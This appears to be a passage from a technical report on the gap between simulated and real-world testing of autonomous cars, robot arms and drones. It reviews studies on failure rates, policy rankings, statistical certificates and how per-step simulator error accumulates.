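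One small car was enough to produce both errors. In Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the researchers built a virtual copy of a model car and of the room it drove in, then ran the same tests in both. They used two driving systems. In the "end-to-end" system, a network that had learned from recorded human driving turns camera images directly into steering. The "modular" system has separate programs that find obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path and follow it. Neither is a reinforcement learning agent. These are the failures on the harder courses:

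| System and course | Simulation | Real car | Real car, virtual obstacles in real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| modular, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| end-to-end, different room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The difference in the first row is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008), but the difference in the second could be (p = 0.08). The researchers also tested why the modular system failed. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real and simulated cars each finished all eight runs. The fault was therefore in how the car perceived obstacles, and it didn't appear in simulation because the simulated depth image lacked real noise.

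This matters for the highway, where the simulator gives Vu's agents the exact position and speed of each car they observe. ProB gets the same numbers, so a shield in a real car would depend on the same sensors as the agent. The highway tests leave out the part that failed here. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports a similar distinction among practitioners, who think a simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

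The last row of the table also shows what can happen in an untested situation. The end-to-end car finished all ten of its real runs in the first room but failed all three in the second, which had a different floor and background. A developer who had tested only the real car, and only in the first room, would have been just as surprised by these failures as one who had relied on the simulator.

### Rankings transfer better than failure rates

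Robot arms provide more evidence, because researchers can repeat the same task cheaply. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five control systems on a low-cost arm and on its virtual copy, with the same 45 arrangements of objects. Four of them are networks that learned from demonstrations, and the fifth is a language model that writes control code and leaves the grasping to one of those networks. None had seen data from the real arm in this study:

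| Control system | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Part of the difference came from a plastic bin that was much lighter than its virtual copy, so the real arm kept knocking it away. Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound.

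Other simulators instead underestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in a simulation reconstructed from the real scene than on the robot. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34 per cent of simulated ones. In both studies, the simulator again never ranked the worse of two policies above the better one on these tasks. A developer therefore has some reason to trust a simulated comparison between policies, but cannot know without real trials whether the simulated failure rate is too high or too low.

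Even the comparisons need care when the results are close. The control systems in Hickok's study differed by about 7 points or more in simulation, but Vu's two shields differed by only 0.1 points with the ordinary agents, and a small error in the simulator could reverse their order.

A few real trials can correct the simulated rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated situations and repeat some of these in reality. In its simplest form, their estimate is

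real success ≈ average of all additional simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs

Suppose an arm succeeds in 70 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. In 100 further pairs of matched simulated and real runs, it succeeds 72 times in simulation and 60 times in reality. Subtracting this 12-point gap from the 70 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 58 per cent. If the two results differ in 18 of the pairs, the typical error of this estimate is about 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the 100 real trials alone. Without a simulator, the developer would need about 136 real trials to get the same precision.

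Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials in their experiments. The saving comes from situations where the simulator and the robot agree, so it disappears if they fail in different situations. If a car crashes once in 100,000 runs, a hundred matched pairs would almost certainly contain no real crash, so the correction could not reveal that the simulator misses crashes.

### A statistical certificate and its hardware trials

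Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained networks in simulation, verified them by statistical model checking, and then ran them on real machines. One machine was a cart that balances a pole, and the other was a drone with four rotors. Their method begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple controller provably works under a simplified model. It then repeats these steps:

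1. Train the network on some situations from the region. The training program changes the weights at random and moves them towards the changes that work best.
2. Simulate new random situations. If the network breaks a limit or earns too little reward, add the situation to the training set and return to step 1.
3. If the network passes, enlarge the region in one direction and start again.

The result is a network, a region and a certificate. With 99 per cent confidence, the network breaks a safety limit or misses its minimum reward in at most 1 per cent of simulated runs. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough to establish this.

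The final region was 6 times as large as the initial one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. The cart's state has 4 variables and the drone's has 12, so if these figures are volumes, as the mathematical formulation suggests, both regions grew by an average of 57 per cent in each direction.

The certificate holds only if the simulator is right, the run has the tested length, and the disturbances follow the assumed distribution. For the more robust of the two versions, the assumed disturbances were random errors of about 5 per cent in the measurements and 1 per cent in the commands.

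The starting states must also be spread evenly over the region. With 12 dimensions, only 1 in 4,096 evenly spread states lies in the inner half of the range in every dimension, so 459 test runs would probably include none. A drone that always starts close to its target would therefore start where there were few or no test runs. Starting there is presumably easier, but the certificate does not establish this.

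The method also tests one network after another until one passes. If it tests 50 networks that each have a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40 per cent. Unless the researchers divide the permitted error among the attempts, the 99 per cent confidence applies to a single test and not to the whole search.

On the real cart, the robust version settled in 58 to 86 control steps, or less than two seconds, even with a large fan blowing at it. The simple controller usually took more than 900 steps. On the real drone, both learned versions completed their course with the fan on, while the simple controller failed. These results are encouraging because the simulation did not include the fan.

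Curcio and colleagues report settling times and tracking errors, not failure rates, and a handful of flights is too few to test a failure limit of 1 per cent. They ran only verified or mathematically certified controllers on the real machines, so the trials don't show whether the networks that failed verification would have done worse.

After the first stage of training, each network had passed verification for the small initial region. But the less robust cart network failed to stabilise the pole in deployment tests, and neither drone network finished its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. The tests may have taken the machines outside the small region, where the certificate did not apply. Either way, a valid certificate from one simulator was not enough to predict success elsewhere, and the size of the verified region was a better predictor.

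### How small errors add up over 60 steps

Suppose a simulator is slightly wrong in every step. To measure this, we can imagine the simulator and the real road side by side, starting from the same state and with the same action. Let e be the largest probability that their next states differ, when we pair their random results as favourably as possible. Both stay together for a whole run of 60 steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)⁶⁰. If they stay together, either both crash or neither does. Therefore

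real crash probability ≤ simulated crash probability + 1 − (1 − e)⁶⁰

After 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, the simulated crash probability is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The limit for the real road is much higher:

| Error per step (e) | Added over 60 steps | Limit on the real crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

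More simulated runs reduce only the 0.3 per cent. If the simulator errs in 1 in 1,000 steps, the limit is still 5.8 per cent after ten million clean runs. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent after 1,000 clean runs, the developer would have to show that the simulator errs in no more than about 1 in 8,500 steps in every state the agent may reach.

The formula counts every difference as a crash, which is the worst case. Most differences are small, and their importance depends on whether they grow. Vu's operation FASTER allows a loss of 0.05 metres per second in each step. If a real car lost that much speed every second compared with the simulated one, without correction, then after 60 seconds it would be 3 metres per second slower and about 90 metres behind, even though the loss in each step would look harmless.

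An agent that observes the road at every step can correct such errors. If it removed half of the existing speed difference each second, the difference would never exceed 0.1 metres per second. But once an error has brought the car into a situation that never came up in training, the agent's next decision may make things worse.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measured the error per step between a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot and the Gazebo simulator. An earlier controller, which allowed for a fixed error but not for random variation, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. They then ran the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and command, calculated a limit on the average error, and designed a controller to tolerate errors within that limit. That controller had no collisions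 in 1,000 runs.

The published limit on the position error is about 0.11 units per step, which adds up to 6.7 units over 60 steps, more than the 4-unit width of the floor. The formula and constants in the paper appear to give only 0.02 per step, but that still adds up to 1.3 units. The controller works because it measures the robot's position again at every step, so it never has to rely on the sum. Even so, the guarantee covers only the robot's average path, which can clear an obstacle that some individual runs hit.
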